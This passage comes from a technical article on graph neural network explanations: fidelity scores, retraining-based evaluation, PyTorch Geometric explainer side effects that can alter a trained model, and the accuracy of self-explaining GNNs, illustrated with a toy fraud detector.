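They use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average the results over 50 random removals for each graph. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original scores. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves every graph intact, which avoids unusual inputs but gives every explanation a score of zero.

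In the fraud example, the robust scores rank the explanations correctly. If each payment in the loop has a 10% chance of removal, the loop breaks 19% of the time, and the average drop is about 0.15. If each of the other 18 payments has the same chance of removal, 16 or 17 of them usually remain, and the average drop is about 0.08. So the loop now has the higher robust Fid+ (0.15 against 0.08) and the lower robust Fid− (0.08 against 0.15).

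Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on trained networks by taking graphs with a known correct explanation and damaging that explanation by varying amounts. A good Fid+ should fall steadily as the damage grows, giving a rank correlation of −1. For a GCN on MUTAG, the correlation was −0.19 for the original Fid+ and −1.00 for the robust version. The robust version was at or near −1 in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

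The eighth, a graph isomorphism network (GIN, a design that sums over neighbours) on the Tree-Grid dataset, was a complete failure. The correlation was +1.00, so more damage always meant a better score. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task, but in their own results it reached 97% test accuracy, against 94% for the GCN. It is at least as plausible that the GIN recognised its targets by something other than the grids the researchers had planted. If so, the robust scores might have been accurate in rating the "correct" explanation poorly for this network.

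The method also needs a suitable α₁. On one synthetic dataset, the correlation turned positive once α₁ went above about 0.2. The method still gives a perfect Fid− to the whole graph, which is useless as an explanation.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, start from the related idea that if an explanation contains everything that matters, changes elsewhere should barely affect the prediction. Their score, OAR, keeps the explanation fixed and randomly adds and deletes edges in the rest of the graph to produce many altered graphs. A second network, trained beforehand to reconstruct graphs from the same dataset, then tries to reconstruct each one. Altered graphs that it reconstructs badly are probably unusual, so they get little weight. OAR then takes the weighted average of the GNN's predictions on the altered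 graphs, and the closer this is to the original prediction, the better the explanation scores.

Training the second network took 93.7% of OAR's running time on a dataset of 70,000 digit graphs. SimOAR, the simplified version, drops that network and limits the share of edges that may change, on the grounds that graphs with few changes are seldom very unusual.

Fang and colleagues used each score to rank six explainers and compared the ranking with one based on recall, the share of the known correct edges that an explainer finds. They also tested an earlier repair from *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), in which a generative model builds a plausible full graph around the explanation before the GNN sees it. The figures give the share of explainer pairs that each score put in the same order as recall did:

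| Dataset | Keep only the explanation | Generated surroundings | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Digits as graphs | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenic molecules | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Six explainers make only 15 pairs, so swapping one pair changes a figure by about 0.07. OAR and SimOAR mostly differ by one to three pairs. Their advantage over the older scores on the digits is much too large to dismiss as a few swapped pairs.

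Fang and colleagues also explain why generated surroundings can mislead. In their molecule data, compounds with a harmless chlorine atom always carry a mutagenic amino group. Given the chlorine alone, the generative model tends to add the amino group, so the GNN predicts "mutagenic" and the chlorine is wrongly credited with the prediction. OAR has a milder version of this weakness, since its weights come from a network that is hard to inspect. SimOAR avoids it and takes roughly half as long per graph, so Fang and colleagues recommend it as the usual replacement for deletion-based scores, though it is still several times slower than they are.

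As with STORE's results, a score that agrees with the known edges does not necessarily reflect what the network uses. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that for some nodes in BA-Shapes, the triangle or square within the house led to the correct class almost as reliably as the whole house.

### Replacing messages with noise

Luo, Yin and colleagues keep the graph whole and change how the explainer hides information. Their method, NICE, mixes each message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

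altered message = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

The network gets the true message when ρ = 1 and pure noise when ρ = 0. Because ε points in a random direction, the average squared size of the altered message is ρ|m|² + (1 − ρ)|m|² = |m|² for every ρ, so the noise hides the message's content without making the message smaller on average.

NICE then searches for the least restoration that recovers the original prediction. At each step it runs the GNN with 16 draws of noise and measures how much support the predicted class loses. It adjusts the values of ρ to reduce the average loss, the variation between draws and the total amount restored. Finally, it moves from full noise to this solution in small steps and credits each edge with its share of the improvement. The GNN's weights stay fixed, but the method needs access to the messages inside the network, so it won't work on a model that returns only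 predictions.

On eight molecular datasets, NICE ranked the known correct edges better than nine alternatives, including random choice. On one task about the rings in a molecule, it scored 84, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the best alternative scored 71. Its advantage was smaller on most of the others.

The evidence that noise is a gentler alteration is harder to interpret. On a ring-counting task, ordinary masks built from the correct edges reduced support for the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, while noise reduced it by only 0.02. But when Luo, Yin and colleagues kept the true messages on randomly chosen edges instead, noise still reduced it by just 0.04. The small drops therefore show that noise disturbs the network less, but not that this kind of query can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The better rankings are stronger evidence that it can.

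### Retraining on the altered graphs

An altered graph is no longer unusual to a model that has trained on many like it. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) applies this idea to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and other entities. It leaves the target model unchanged and trains a second GNN, the evaluator, on graphs with missing edges. The training removes distant edges more often than those near the entities in the question, because explanations tend to be local. The explainer can then learn from the evaluator's predictions on small subgraphs, though the evaluator is not the model being explained.

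Other researchers retrain in order to grade explanations. The best-known method, ROAR, came from work on image classifiers: remove the pixels that an explainer considers most important from every image, train the classifier again, and see how much accuracy it loses. Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs in GInX-Eval, which works as follows:

1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph with the explainer.
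2. Delete the top fraction t of the ranked edges.
3. Continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs, which is known as fine-tuning.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat for values of t from 10% upwards.

The score is GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy, so a high score means that the explainer found edges the retrained model needed to predict accurately.

GInX-Eval measures what a model can learn after the explanation is deleted from the data, which may differ from what the original model uses. Suppose every fraudulent account in a bank's data contains a loop of payments and also receives money at night, and the deployed model relies only on the loop. An explainer correctly identifies the loop, and GInX-Eval deletes it from every graph. The fine-tuned model then learns to use the night payments, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation gets the same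 score as an irrelevant one.

A clear drop in accuracy is good evidence that the original model used something in the deleted edges. If it had ignored them, its method would still work on the reduced graphs, and a model trained well on those graphs could match its accuracy. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weak evidence that the original model ignored the edges.

This asymmetry matters for GInX-Eval's finding that deleting random edges did more damage than deleting those chosen by several established explainers, including PGExplainer and the gradient-based Grad-CAM. Amara and colleagues conclude that these explainers are no better than random. But random deletion spreads across the whole graph and can damage every copy of a repeated clue, whereas deleting the one copy an explainer correctly identifies leaves the others for the fine-tuned model to use. The finding therefore shows that the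 chosen edges were replaceable, but not that the explainers misdescribed the original model.

Amara and colleagues still make a good case for retraining. They tested it on synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid, deleting the edges known to be uninformative before the informative ones. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell as soon as the uninformative edges were deleted, which made useless edges look important. After fine-tuning, accuracy stayed level until the informative edges were deleted, then fell sharply. They argue that fine-tuning is necessary to separate the loss of information from the effect of unusual graphs. Because GInX-Eval requires so much training, they present it as an occasional check on explainers, datasets and other scores rather than a routine measure.

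Retraining is also useful to some users, such as a chemist who cares less about how one GNN works than about which bonds carry information about toxicity. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the answer comes from a new model. For a bank that must justify a decision by its deployed model, SimOAR or robust fidelity is the better choice, because both query that model. If the bank does run GInX-Eval, it should fine-tune a copy, since step 3 changes the weights of the model it is given.

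## Can explanation software leave a trained model altered by accident?

Explanation software can alter a trained model by accident. Post-hoc explainers don't update the weights, but the software that runs them often writes temporary data into the model object, switches its mode and computes gradients through it. If the software doesn't undo all of this, the model can give different predictions afterwards even though its weights haven't changed.

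PyTorch Geometric runs GNNExplainer and its other explanation algorithms through a wrapper class called Explainer. The wrapper's source code shows how a trained model could be changed by accident, but not how often this happens.

### One call to the Explainer

In version 2.7.0 of PyTorch Geometric's file *explainer.py*, a request to explain a prediction with GNNExplainer leads to these steps:

1. The Explainer notes whether the model is in training or evaluation mode, switches it to evaluation mode, runs it on the full graph and switches it back. The result supplies the label to explain.
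2. It notes the mode again and switches to evaluation mode again.
3. GNNExplainer creates a mask with one number per edge and writes it into every message-passing layer.
4. It adjusts the mask, by default for 100 repetitions.
5. It clears the mask from the layers.
6. The Explainer restores the mode it noted in step 2.

Step 3 is necessary because a GNN builds its messages inside its layers, where an outside program cannot easily reach them. A mask over node features is simpler, since GNNExplainer can multiply the features by it before passing them to the model. For an edge mask, the function `set_masks` in PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py* gives each layer the mask and sets a flag called `explain` to true. While that flag is on, the layer multiplies every message by the mask value for its edge. `clear_masks` later empties the mask and resets the flag.

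GNNExplainer's mask is temporary and not one of the model's weights, but GNNExplainer stores it as a Parameter, the type PyTorch uses for weights. PyTorch automatically registers any Parameter assigned to a layer, so the mask appears in the model's list of trainable parameters until step 5. Saving the model during that time would save the mask along with the weights.

Debian's *pytorch-geometric* page records the arrival of a newer version, 2.8.1, in October 2026. The 2.8 release notes for PyTorch Geometric (PyG) list no changes to the explanation code, and the documentation page *torch_geometric.explain* still carries a warning that the module "may not be stable".

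### When an explanation fails halfway

If step 4 fails, the program skips steps 5 and 6, and the masks stay in the layers. Python's try/finally construct runs clean-up code even if an error interrupts the main code, but the Explainer does not use it in versions 2.6.1 or 2.7.0.

A typing mistake is enough to leave a trained model altered. Suppose an analyst asks for an explanation of account 12,000 in a graph with only 10,000 accounts. Step 1 succeeds because it covers the whole graph. GNNExplainer then writes its masks, runs the model and looks up result 12,000, which raises an error. If the analyst is working in a notebook, the model stays in memory with the starting mask nearly unchanged, giving each edge a weight of about 0.5. In the toy fraud detector, that mask lowers the account's probability of fraud from 0.82 to about 0.62, which is below the bank's threshold of 0.7. The model's trained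 weights are still 0.5 and −1.

GNNExplainer's own checks can also leave a model altered. In PyTorch Geometric's code, the first iteration raises an error if the node features had no effect on the output, as would happen with a model that learns a representation for each node and ignores the features it receives. The edge masks are already in place by then.

How soon anyone notices the mask depends on the next graph. If the graph has as many edges as the mask has numbers, the layers apply the mask without warning. Otherwise, a layer usually stops with an error. The forum thread *AssertionError when calling pytorch geometrics GNNexplainer* concerns a model that processes two graphs, one for a cell and one for a drug. `set_masks` writes the same mask into the layers for both, so the mask cannot fit both graphs unless they have the same number of edges.

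A second explanation can then hide the problem. Its first prediction, in step 1, goes through the old masks, so the Explainer may record the wrong label and explain that label. If this second call finishes, it clears the masks and the model works normally again, so an analyst who checks the model only then will find nothing wrong.

### Issue 9653

GNNExplainer leaves some traces in the model even when it finishes normally. In September 2024, the GitHub user he-jesse (2024) reported one of them in issue 9653, *RuntimeError when using CaptumExplainer after GNNExplainer*. The user ran GNNExplainer on a small GCN and then ran CaptumExplainer on the same model. CaptumExplainer, which gives PyTorch Geometric access to the Captum library's explanation methods, crashed. Both explainers worked when run in the opposite order.

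The code suggests that the error comes from how masks are cleared and reset. `clear_masks` empties the mask but leaves the name `_edge_mask` registered for a Parameter, so PyTorch won't accept an ordinary tensor (an array of numbers) there. A comment in `set_masks` describes the workaround of first converting the next mask into a Parameter. The conversion creates a new tensor with no link to the calculation behind the old one. When Captum then tries to compute the gradient with respect to the old tensor, which the model never used, PyTorch raises the error. GNNExplainer is unaffected because its masks are Parameters from the start.

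Issue 9653 is evidence that an explanation can leave state behind in a model, but not that it alters predictions. An empty place for a mask doesn't affect ordinary predictions, and he-jesse reported only the crash. The crash also interrupted the explanation before the Explainer could restore the model's mode. PyTorch creates models in training mode, so the crash would have left he-jesse's new model in evaluation mode.

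The issue was open and had no replies in September 2024. He-jesse was using PyTorch Geometric (PyG) 2.5.2, and the conversion remains in 2.6.1. The release notes for PyG 2.7 and 2.8 list no fix. The project's tests would probably not catch this kind of fault, because those in *test_gnn_explainer.py* check that GNNExplainer has discarded its copy of the masks, but not that the model is unchanged.

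### An explainer that doesn't clean up

GraphMaskExplainer, another algorithm in the library, looks for messages that the network could do without. It leaves much more behind than GNNExplainer does. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, from version 2.6.0, it makes three changes to the model and never reverses them:

- It marks all the weights as not trainable.
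- It replaces the function that each layer uses to apply masks.
- It turns on each layer's `explain` flag.

Before applying a mask, the replacement function rescales the numbers in each message to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then sets any negative values to zero. When the explanation ends, GraphMaskExplainer removes its learned masks but leaves this rescaling active, so every later prediction uses it.

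The effect could be large. Messages of (2, 4, 6) and (20, 40, 60) both become (0, 0, 1.22). If a fraud detector's messages grow in proportion to the payment, it can no longer distinguish a small payment from one ten times as large. This follows from the code and not from a reported failure, but it is the most worrying fault here because it can happen without an error or a mistake by the user.

Calling `clear_masks` afterwards turns the flag off and should restore the model's ordinary predictions. But the replacement function stays in place and ignores edge masks, which may be why he-jesse saw "a similar thing" with GraphMaskExplainer. The weights also remain frozen, so if the bank later adds a new layer and continues training, only the new layer's weights will change.

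### Modes and running averages

The Explainer saves a single mode flag for the whole model, but every submodule has its own. When the Explainer restores the mode, PyTorch sets every submodule's flag to the saved value. This is harmless if the flags all matched beforehand, as they do in most deployed models.

Some models mix modes on purpose. A bank might keep dropout active in a model that is otherwise in evaluation mode, run each account 50 times, and use the spread of the results to judge how uncertain the model is. Running one explanation leaves dropout off, so all 50 results are then the same and the model appears certain. A developer retraining part of a network may have the opposite problem, because the software returns the whole network to training mode, including a batch-normalisation layer that was meant to stay in evaluation mode.

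With other software, users have to restore the mode themselves. According to the documentation for MindSpore, another deep-learning library, its Deconvolution explainer leaves the network in evaluation mode, and users should switch it back before training it further.

Evaluation mode also protects the running mean and variance in batch normalisation, but the protection has a gap. PGExplainer must train its own network before it can explain anything, and the tests in PyTorch Geometric's file *test_pg_explainer.py* do this by calling its training method directly. That call bypasses the Explainer's switch to evaluation mode. If the GNN is in training mode at the time, every masked graph that passes through it changes the running averages. With PyTorch's default settings, the rule is

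new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × mean of the current data

Suppose the stored mean for one number is 4, and masking halves the typical value to 2. The stored mean falls to 3.8 after one pass, 2.7 after ten and 2.1 after thirty. When the bank switches the model back to evaluation mode, it will process ordinary accounts using averages that come mostly from masked graphs. Its predictions will stay changed even though its weights are the same. Switching the GNN to evaluation mode before training PGExplainer prevents this. Turning off gradients does not, because the update doesn't use them.

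### Gradients left on the weights

GNNExplainer uses only the gradient for its mask, but PyTorch's backward pass also computes a gradient for every trainable weight and adds it to any gradient already stored for that weight. GNNExplainer clears the mask's gradient before each repetition but never clears the weights' gradients, so after 100 repetitions the sum of 100 gradients is stored for each weight.

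These sums do nothing until an optimiser uses them, so they cannot affect a deployed model that never trains again. If training resumes, they can do real damage. In the toy fraud detector, each repetition adds between about −0.7 and −1.1 to the stored gradient for the weight 0.5, which makes a total of at least −70 in size. A single plain gradient step with a step size of 0.01 would then raise the weight from 0.5 to 1.2 or more, and the account's probability of fraud from 0.82 to over 0.99. (Adam would move the weight much less, because it rescales large gradients.)

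Whether this happens depends on where the training loop clears its gradients. PyTorch Geometric's official example, *gnn_explainer.py*, clears them just before each backward pass, which removes any gradients an explainer has left. Some developers clear them after each optimiser step instead. If they run an explanation between steps, its gradients go into the next update. Clearing the gradients after every explanation avoids the problem.

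### Caches and live requests

A GCN layer scales each message according to how many neighbours the sending and receiving nodes have. PyTorch Geometric's version has an option to calculate these factors once and reuse them, along with the list of edges, in all later runs. The option is meant for models that always process the same graph.

An explainer that deletes edges breaks that assumption. If the cache is already full, the layer ignores the shortened list of edges and uses the old one, so the output stays the same and every edge looks unimportant. If the cache is empty, as it is when a service has just restarted, the layer stores the shortened list and uses it for every later prediction. For example, if the first query to a toy detector with such a cache left out the neighbour with value 3, the detector would keep giving the account 0.50 instead of 0.82. GNNExplainer normally avoids this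 because it weakens messages without changing the list of edges.

A shared model can also give wrong answers while an explanation is running. The official example passes the trained model itself to the Explainer, not a copy. If a bank did this inside its live service, a request that arrived during step 4 would go through the masked layers. A service that scores all its accounts in one large graph would return wrong scores without warning, because the number of edges would match the mask. Two explanations running at once could also overwrite each other's masks. The model may be back to normal once they finish, so inspecting it later would not reveal which customers got wrong scores.

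### A before-and-after test

A bank can test an explainer on a deployed model, in evaluation mode, before relying on it:

1. Choose a fixed set of graphs, run the model on each one twice, and store the outputs and the largest difference between the two runs.
2. Compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact stored bytes, for every named weight and buffer. For each submodule, also record the mode, the names of registered parameters, the `explain` flag and any cache. For each weight, record whether it is trainable and has a stored gradient.
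3. Run the explainer once normally and once with a request that makes it fail halfway, such as a node that doesn't exist.
4. After each run, repeat the records in step 2 and compare them.
5. Run the model on the fixed graphs again, without first resetting its mode, and compare the outputs.

The hashes should match exactly, because storing a number involves no arithmetic. The outputs may differ slightly on a graphics processor (GPU), which may add up a node's messages in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round after each addition. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The difference between the two runs in step 1 shows roughly how much variation to allow. If that difference is around 0.000001, a fall from 0.82 to 0.62 has another cause.

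Hashing the weights and buffers would miss most of the faults on its own:

| Fault | Would the hashes reveal it? | Effect on later predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mask left after an error | Yes, as an extra parameter | Wrong until something clears it |
| Empty mask slot (issue 9653) | No | None |
| GraphMaskExplainer's function left active | No | Probably wrong |
| Mixed modes overwritten | No | Wrong if dropout or batch normalisation changes mode |
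| Running averages updated | Yes | Wrong |
| Gradients left on the weights | No | None until an optimiser step |
| Cache filled from an altered graph | No | Wrong |
| Live request during an explanation | No | Wrong only while it runs |

The cache needs a separate test on a freshly loaded model, because step 1 would fill it from the correct graph. The last fault in the table needs a test that sends requests while the explainer is running.

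Explaining a separate copy of the model prevents most of this damage from reaching the original. The copy should be a full one, made with Python's `deepcopy` function, because assigning the model to a second variable only gives the same object another name. Each explanation should use a new copy, so that changes left by one don't affect the next. This requires enough memory for a second model, which is usually a small problem compared with wrong fraud scores.

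Even when an analyst explains a copy of the model, the explainer still shares some state with the rest of the program. GNNExplainer draws its starting masks from PyTorch's global random-number generator, so running it during training changes later random draws and therefore the final weights. All GNNExplainers in a program also share one table of penalty settings. If an analyst creates one with a size penalty of 0.1 and then another without specifying a penalty, the second will also use 0.1 instead of the default of 0.005. Running each explanation in its own process avoids both problems.

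## Does building an explanation step into the network change what it computes?

Building an explanation step into a GNN changes what it computes. When a post-hoc explainer masks edges in the toy fraud detector, removing the mask restores the original prediction of 0.82. A self-explaining GNN has no unmasked prediction to restore, because it uses the mask to make its prediction.

The effect on users is harder to establish. Self-explaining GNNs are often about as accurate as plain ones, but two networks with the same accuracy can still give many people different answers. Two copies of the same network trained from different random seeds can also differ in this way.

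### A mask the prediction depends on

A self-explaining GNN computes classifier(extractor(G)). In the common design that Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, the extractor is a GNN that produces a representation h for every node. It then gives the edge between nodes u and v a probability

p_uv = σ( a(h_u, h_v) )

where a is a small learned function. The classifier is a GNN that predicts the label from the same graph, with every message multiplied by its edge's probability. PGExplainer scores edges in much the same way, but its scores affect only the explanation. Here they affect the answer the bank gets, and the task loss trains the extractor and classifier together.

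By itself, a soft mask like this doesn't limit what the network can compute. If the extractor gives every edge a probability of 1, the classifier receives the whole graph, and the network can compute anything the plain GNN can. Developers therefore use measures such as a penalty, a quota or a different architecture to stop the extractor from keeping every edge.

### GSAT puts a price on every edge

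Many of these networks share a goal called the information bottleneck. For a selected subgraph S and label Y, it is

maximise I(S; Y) − λ · I(S; G)

The first term rewards subgraphs that carry information about the label. The second penalises subgraphs that carry a lot of information about the original graph. GSAT, which Miao, Liu and Li introduced in 2022, replaces these two quantities with bounds that are easier to compute, and minimises

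L = average of −log P_θ(Y | S) + λ · Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

The average is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over random subgraphs in which each edge is kept with its own probability p. The sum runs over all edges and measures how far each p is from r, a number the developer chooses.

With r = 0.7, the penalty on an edge is zero if its probability of being kept is 0.7, 0.36λ if it is certain to be kept, and 1.20λ if it is certain to be dropped. Training therefore moves the probability of an edge that makes no difference to the prediction towards 0.7, not towards 0, and the explanation consists of the edges whose probability rises above 0.7.

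The loss also determines how far an edge rises. Suppose that losing one edge would increase the prediction loss by Δ, and hold everything else fixed. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log( p/(1 − p) ) = log( r/(1 − r) ) + Δ/λ

If Δ/λ is 2, the edge's probability rises to 0.95. If the edge does harm and Δ/λ is −2, its probability falls to 0.24.

These penalties influence which rule the network learns. A rule that needs two particular payments adds at most about 0.7λ to the loss, while one that needs ten adds up to 3.6λ. If both rules fit the data equally well, GSAT's loss favours the shorter one, whereas an ordinary task loss is the same for both.

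The random removals also affect the prediction loss. In the earlier example of accounts with exactly 20 transactions, one network computed 4c + 0.3n − 8 and the other 4c − 2, where c marks a loop of payments and n is the number of transactions. Their outputs were identical on all the training data, so ordinary training gives them the same prediction loss. Under GSAT, suppose the extractor always keeps the loop and keeps each other payment with probability 0.7. A fraudulent account then has about 15 transactions left on average, so the first network's fraud probability falls from 0.88 to about 0.59, while the second network's stays at 0.88. With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest accounts, the first network's prediction loss is about 0.3 and the second's is 0.13.

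The first network would still work if the extractor kept all 20 payments with certainty, but that would add a penalty of 7.1λ to the training loss. Training with GSAT therefore favors the second network, which would also behave differently from the first on a new account with only two payments.

### Quotas, prototypes and kernels

DIR, which Wu, Wang and colleagues also introduced in 2022, keeps a fixed fraction of each graph's edges, those with the highest scores, and treats the rest as background. During training it combines the selected part with backgrounds from other graphs, and it penalises both the average loss and how much the loss varies between backgrounds. This discourages the network from relying on the background.

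A quota is stricter than a price because the network cannot pay to exceed it. If the quota is 25%, an account with 20 payments keeps five. That is three too many if the evidence is a loop of two payments, and seven too few if the evidence is spread over twelve. A rule such as "the account received more than 100,000 in total" is also difficult to apply, because the five selected payments don't determine the total. (The extractor could still convey the answer through its choice of edges, but the result would be a degenerate explanation.)

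Prototype networks replace the final calculation. ProtGNN learns a set of prototypes for each class, which are stored representations of typical examples. According to Proszewska and Siddharth, it compares pieces of the input graph with each prototype, keeps only the highest similarity for each, and passes these values to a linear layer. A molecule with two identical toxic fragments therefore gets the same similarity score as a molecule with one. A plain GNN that adds up its nodes' representations could distinguish them.

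SE-GNN, from *Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021), uses real examples instead of learned ones. It finds the K labelled nodes whose features and surrounding edges are most similar to those of the node being classified, and predicts from their labels. The labelled nodes are therefore part of the predictor. If a bank corrected the label of one account, predictions for similar accounts could change immediately, without any change to the weights. Explainability is also part of the reason SE-GNN compares nodes using a single message-passing layer, since a deep GNN would mix structural information into the representations and make the similarity harder to interpret.

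Graph kernel networks learn small graphs, called filters, and compare them with the neighbourhood of each node. They often measure similarity by counting how many walks along edges the two graphs share. The network combines the similarities for each filter, and a small neural network turns the totals into a prediction.

Proszewska and Siddharth tested several such networks with AIM, their set of ten measures of explanation quality, and used the results to design a new one, xGKN. xGKN counts only walks that start at the node in question, so a high similarity gives information about that node. It also divides the similarities by their overall size and measures how evenly they are spread across the nodes. KerGNN, an earlier kernel network, averages or adds them instead.

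This last change alters what the network can distinguish. If every node's similarity to every filter doubled, a sum would double too, but xGKN's measure would stay the same. Proszewska and Siddharth introduced this measure to encourage more varied filters, but it discards information about the overall strength of the match.

An explanation module can also change the network without taking part in its predictions. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) presents GCSGNN, a network that explains a whole class with a few reusable edits. An encoder turns each graph into a list of numbers, and a predictor classifies the list. An edit overwrites a few of these numbers with learned values so that the predictor switches from the undesired class to the desired one. A decoder converts the edited list back into a graph that a person can inspect.

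Ordinary predictions never pass through the edits or the decoder, but both still affect them through training. The training loss includes terms for how well the edits switch the class and how well the decoder rebuilds the graphs, and these terms help set the encoder's weights. On MUTAG, the finished network's edits worked for 99.8% of the undesired graphs. When Zheng, He and Li trained the edits after the predictor, as a post-hoc explainer would, this coverage fell more than in any other variant they tested. Freezing an already trained encoder also reduced coverage substantially, while freezing the predictor reduced it less. Joint training seems to have worked largely by reshaping the encoder's representations to suit the explanations. The paper does not compare GCSGNN's accuracy with a plain GNN's, so the effect of joint training on accuracy remains unclear.

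### Averaging the graph is not averaging the predictions

GSAT's probabilities invite a natural reading: an edge with p = 0.5 is in the explanation half the time, and the prediction is the average over the resulting subgraphs. Computing this average exactly is impractical, since a graph with m edges has 2^m possible subgraphs. Attention-based networks such as GSAT instead run the classifier once on a single graph whose edges have the weights p. Chen, Bian and colleagues show that this shortcut can give a different answer:

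classifier(average subgraph) ≠ average of classifier(subgraph)

The problem appears even in a linear network once it has two layers. Suppose an undirected edge with p = 0.5 joins an account to its only neighbour. Some of the account's information travels to the neighbour in the first layer and returns in the second. In the weighted graph, the network multiplies it by 0.5 each time, so a quarter comes back. In the sampled graphs, all of it comes back when the edge is present and none when the edge is absent, so on average half comes back.

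Non-linear layers add further errors. For example, a unit might detect a loop of two payments by computing max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1), where m₁ and m₂ are the payments' weights. If both weights are 0.5, the unit outputs 0 on the weighted graph and misses the loop. In subgraphs sampled by keeping each payment independently with probability 0.5, both payments are present a quarter of the time, so the unit's average output is 0.25.

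Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that a linear GNN with more than one layer cannot, in general, match the average over subgraphs. They also measured how much a network's prediction changes when random weights replace the extractor's. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a version that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs, so the extractor's choices influenced GSAT's predictions less than they should have.

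The proposed repair, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing, so that no weight multiplies the same information twice. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs, classifies each one and averages the results. After this training, GMT-sam freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on its output, so that later predictions don't require repeated sampling.

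Most of the accuracy gain comes from the new classifier. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested this on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset in which each graph joins a small motif to a larger base. The motif determines the label, but in the training data the base also tends to match the label, with a strength b of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Averaged over the three strengths, GSAT was 45.5% accurate with a GIN backbone (the underlying GNN design). GMT-sam reached 47.5% with its original classifier and 56.8% with the new one. Training a new classifier for GSAT raised its average by only about one point, so GMT-sam's sampling seems to have produced a better extractor.

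The same experiment shows that many predictions can change while the explanations stay the same. At b = 0.5, the new classifier raised GMT-sam's accuracy from 46.9% to 60.1%. At least 13% of the predictions must have changed, even though the frozen extractor gave every edge the same score as before.

### Accuracy against plain networks

Chen, Bian and colleagues also compared these networks with plain ones. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the HIV molecules, where it gives ROC-AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. PNA is a GNN design that combines several ways of aggregating messages.

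| Dataset | Plain GIN | DIR | GSAT, GIN | GMT-sam, GIN | Plain PNA | GSAT, PNA | GMT-sam, PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV molecules | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Sentences as graphs | 82.7 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Digits as graphs | 95.7 | 88.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | 39.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 60.1 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
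| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.7 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 67.9 |

The constraint helps most on Spurious-Motif, where it can remove a misleading base. GMT-sam beats the plain GIN there by 15 to 20 points, far more than the variation between runs. But the constraint doesn't always help. GSAT loses 10 points with PNA at b = 0.9, and DIR loses 7 points on the digits. DIR's explanations on the digits are also worse than chance, so it may have been keeping the wrong edges.

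The backbone affects accuracy even more than the mask does. Without any explanation step, switching from GIN to PNA raises accuracy on Spurious-Motif by 23 to 28 points. Comparing a self-explaining PNA with a plain GIN would therefore mostly measure the effect of the backbone rather than that of the explanation step.

Results on smaller datasets can contradict each other. Proszewska and Siddharth found ProtGNN 8 points more accurate than a plain GIN on MUTAG (89.4% against 81.5%). Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, found it 10 points less accurate (78% against 88%). MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and Liu, Ma and colleagues tested on a tenth of them, so each molecule accounted for about 5 points of accuracy in a run. Their own network, GraphOracle, which classifies a graph by its similarity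 to a set of extracted subgraphs, scored 91%, or about three more correct predictions than GIN across all five runs.

The results of Liu, Ma and colleagues are steadier on their larger datasets. On Mutagenicity, which has 4,337 molecules, the plain GIN was 81.9% accurate, ProtGNN 80.4% and GraphOracle 76.1%. PGIB, which combines prototypes with an information bottleneck, was 75.0% accurate. On a synthetic dataset where GIN scored 99.8%, PGIB scored 54%, close to guessing. It was only 51% accurate on its training data, so it had failed to learn the task. The constraint may be the cause, but they ran PGIB with its default settings and tuned GraphOracle extensively, so the comparison may be unfair to PGIB.

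xGKN comes close to GIN on most of the AIM study's datasets. It scored 74.5% on a protein dataset, where GIN scored 75.4% and KerGNN 70.7%. It was slightly ahead of GIN on MUTAG (84.2% against 81.5%) and slightly behind on a synthetic dataset of several shapes (92.8% against 94.5%), but all these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

For a bank with a plain GIN, though, xGKN's explanations may not justify switching. On one synthetic dataset, their overlap with the known correct nodes was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for a post-hoc gradient method applied to the plain GIN. On MUTAG, xGKN scored 0.80 and the gradient method 0.78. xGKN had a clearer lead only on the dataset of several shapes, where it scored 0.31 against 0.21.

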